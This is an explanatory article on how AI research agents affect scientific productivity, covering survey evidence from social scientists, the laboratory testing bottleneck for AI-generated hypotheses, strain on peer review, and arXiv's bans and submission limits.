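Seven hours a week is more than data analysis alone could save. By SciNet's estimates, all research tasks together take less than 15 hours of a 40-hour week, so saving seven hours would cut research time almost in half. Scientists may also be saving time on teaching and administration, working much longer weeks, or overestimating their savings, perhaps because they forget the time spent finding an agent's mistakes. Comparing similar scientists with and without AI would be more reliable than using their own estimates.

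Besides the time spent verifying AI output, respondents reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a shift toward safer questions. The formula's checking term covers verification, but not the shift toward safer questions, which can make a project less worth doing even if it runs faster. This shift may happen because models trained on existing papers suggest ideas close to those papers, or because researchers choose questions an agent can handle easily, such as those that existing datasets can answer. However, respondents also reported gaining more insights from other fields, which could lead to less conventional work.

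An older study by Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), points to a similar conflict between individual and collective benefits. They used a language model to find AI-assisted research among 41.3 million papers, and concluded that AI tools increase individual scientists' impact while narrowing the range of topics science covers. The papers predate today's research agents, and scientists who adopt new tools may choose popular topics anyway, so the study is only indirect evidence about agents.

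### More working papers but no more journal submissions

Anthropic surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026 about how much they had done at each stage of research over the previous six months. Those who used coding agents every week had posted about half a working paper more than those in the same discipline and at the same career stage who didn't, a difference of around 75%. They had also started about a quarter of a project more, or around 10%, and applied for more grants. They had not submitted more new papers to journals or resubmitted more revised ones.

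Agents would produce this pattern if they sped up the early stages and left the later ones unchanged. The submissions may also come later, since most users had adopted agents recently and papers take time to reach a journal.

But the survey can't show that the agents caused any of these differences, because the people who chose to use them differed from the rest in other ways. Among economists, 39% used coding agents, compared with 6% of public health researchers, and doctoral students were more likely to use them than tenured professors. The comparison adjusts for discipline and career stage, but not for university, and researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use agents. It also can't adjust for ambition or for how many half-finished projects someone had. A researcher with five datasets waiting has more reason to try an agent, and would probably have posted more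 papers than others even without one.

The timing is another reason for doubt. Public discussion of Claude Code increased sharply in late December 2025, about halfway through the six months the survey covered. Researchers who adopted an agent in January would have written many of their reported papers without it. The survey also did not measure the quality of the papers, which matters if part of the increase is drafts that nobody will want to publish.

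A randomized experiment can separate the effect of using an agent from the traits of the people who choose to use one. Anthropic's survey was the first stage of such an experiment. According to a recruitment notice for the study at MIT, half the participants get access to Claude Code for two months, and the others are paid for taking part. Because access is random, the two groups should have similar ambition and numbers of unfinished projects on average, so a later difference in output would be good evidence of an effect.

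The experiment was still running in May 2026, and no results seem to have appeared by early December. The experiment may underestimate the effect if people in the comparison group buy their own subscriptions. Two months is also too short to follow most projects from a first analysis to a journal, so it will probably provide more evidence about starting projects than about finishing them.

The social scientists expected AI to help them write papers more than it would help their field. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher meant more productive, 88% rated AI's effect on writing publishable papers above 5, but 70% were less optimistic about its effect on the social sciences as a whole. Anthropic suggests they may worry about more competition for attention, or about colleagues using AI for selective reporting.

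### Ideas waiting for the laboratory

In laboratory sciences, the next bottleneck is usually physical work. About 40% of working hours in fields such as chemistry, biomedicine and materials science go to manual tasks, which current agents can't take over in most laboratories. Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Google's AI co-scientist, told R&D World that the difficulty is shifting from running experiments to choosing which ones to run, because an AI can generate thousands of ideas and a laboratory can't test them all.

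Suppose a laboratory can test four ideas a month, and AI increases the supply of ideas from four a month to 20. The laboratory still tests four, and the other 16 join a queue that grows to 192 untested ideas after a year. If one idea in ten is right and the laboratory picks at random, it will find about five correct ideas in a year, the same as before.

The extra ideas help only if someone can tell which are better before testing them. If each of the four ideas chosen every month had a one-in-five chance of being right, the laboratory would find about ten correct ideas a year with no extra bench work. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* proposes using AI to compare each hypothesis with earlier experimental results, which might help with this choice. But agents that struggle to work out what rival explanations predict may rank ideas no better than chance.

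AI systems speed up some stages of research much more than others. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman describes two recent systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that did in hours the reading, hypothesis refinement and data interpretation that would usually take a team weeks or months. Robin identified a candidate treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. The treatment still has to go through safety tests and clinical trials, which take years, so saving a few months at the start would get a drug approved only slightly sooner. Picking a candidate that is less likely to fail would help more.

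Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, identifies how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders. Funders who want faster discoveries may therefore get more from spending on automated laboratories and shared testing facilities than from spending more on generating ideas. Computational fields need these facilities less, but they face a backlog at journals.

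### Pressure on peer review and publishing

Reviewers are researchers too, and they don't gain time when other people write faster. If three reviewers each spend five hours on a paper that took 500 hours to produce, the review adds 3% to the total work. OmniScientist can produce a paper in 29 minutes. The same review would take 31 times as long as that, and the reviewers would do almost all the work of finding out whether the paper is any good.

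Automated reviewers would shift this burden back to machines, but the agent referees described earlier could hardly distinguish a disclosed weakness from a hidden one. For now, publishers mostly try to stop careless papers from reaching human reviewers.

One sign of carelessness is a reference to a work that doesn't exist. In a study in *The Lancet* described by ChatAI, Columbia University researchers checked 2.5 million biomedical papers and found such references in about one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. The rate rose tenfold in about two years, although more than 99% of papers still had none. It is weak evidence of how many papers contain other kinds of errors, because software can look up every reference in a database, but most other errors are harder to find.

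The preprint server arXiv, where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers before peer review, has responded with a series of restrictions. It first stopped accepting most review and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. According to The Decoder, arXiv had never officially accepted such papers, but moderators had let them in at their discretion.

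In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit obviously AI-generated work, 404 Media reported. Authors are responsible for everything in their papers, including an AI's mistakes. A ban requires what arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, called "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to CERN Courier (2026). Such evidence includes invented references and leftover comments from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers.

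This high standard protects honest authors from false accusations, but it also means the ban catches only people who didn't read their own papers. An agent's paper with real references, a working script and a wrong conclusion would pass. The incentive to post papers also remains. In *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*, Grove quotes the view that in computer science and AI, a complete paper on arXiv now confers status, as a journal article does in other fields.

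On October 1, 2026, arXiv went further and limited each author to two new submissions a month, with no more than three active at once. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". The count alone doesn't show how much of the growth came from AI, because the number of researchers and their habits also change.

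Submissions rose again in October, by 4% from September to a record 42,152, *Times Higher Education* reported in November. Doubling in two years works out at about 3% a month, so the limit had no visible effect on the total in its first month. One month is too short to be sure, because submissions vary with the season and might have risen faster without the limit. But there is reason to expect a small effect, since few researchers ever wrote more than two papers a month, and a group of five can in principle still submit ten by taking turns. The limit restrains people who mass-produce papers, but it would not stop many thousands of researchers from each using an agent to write one extra paper a year.
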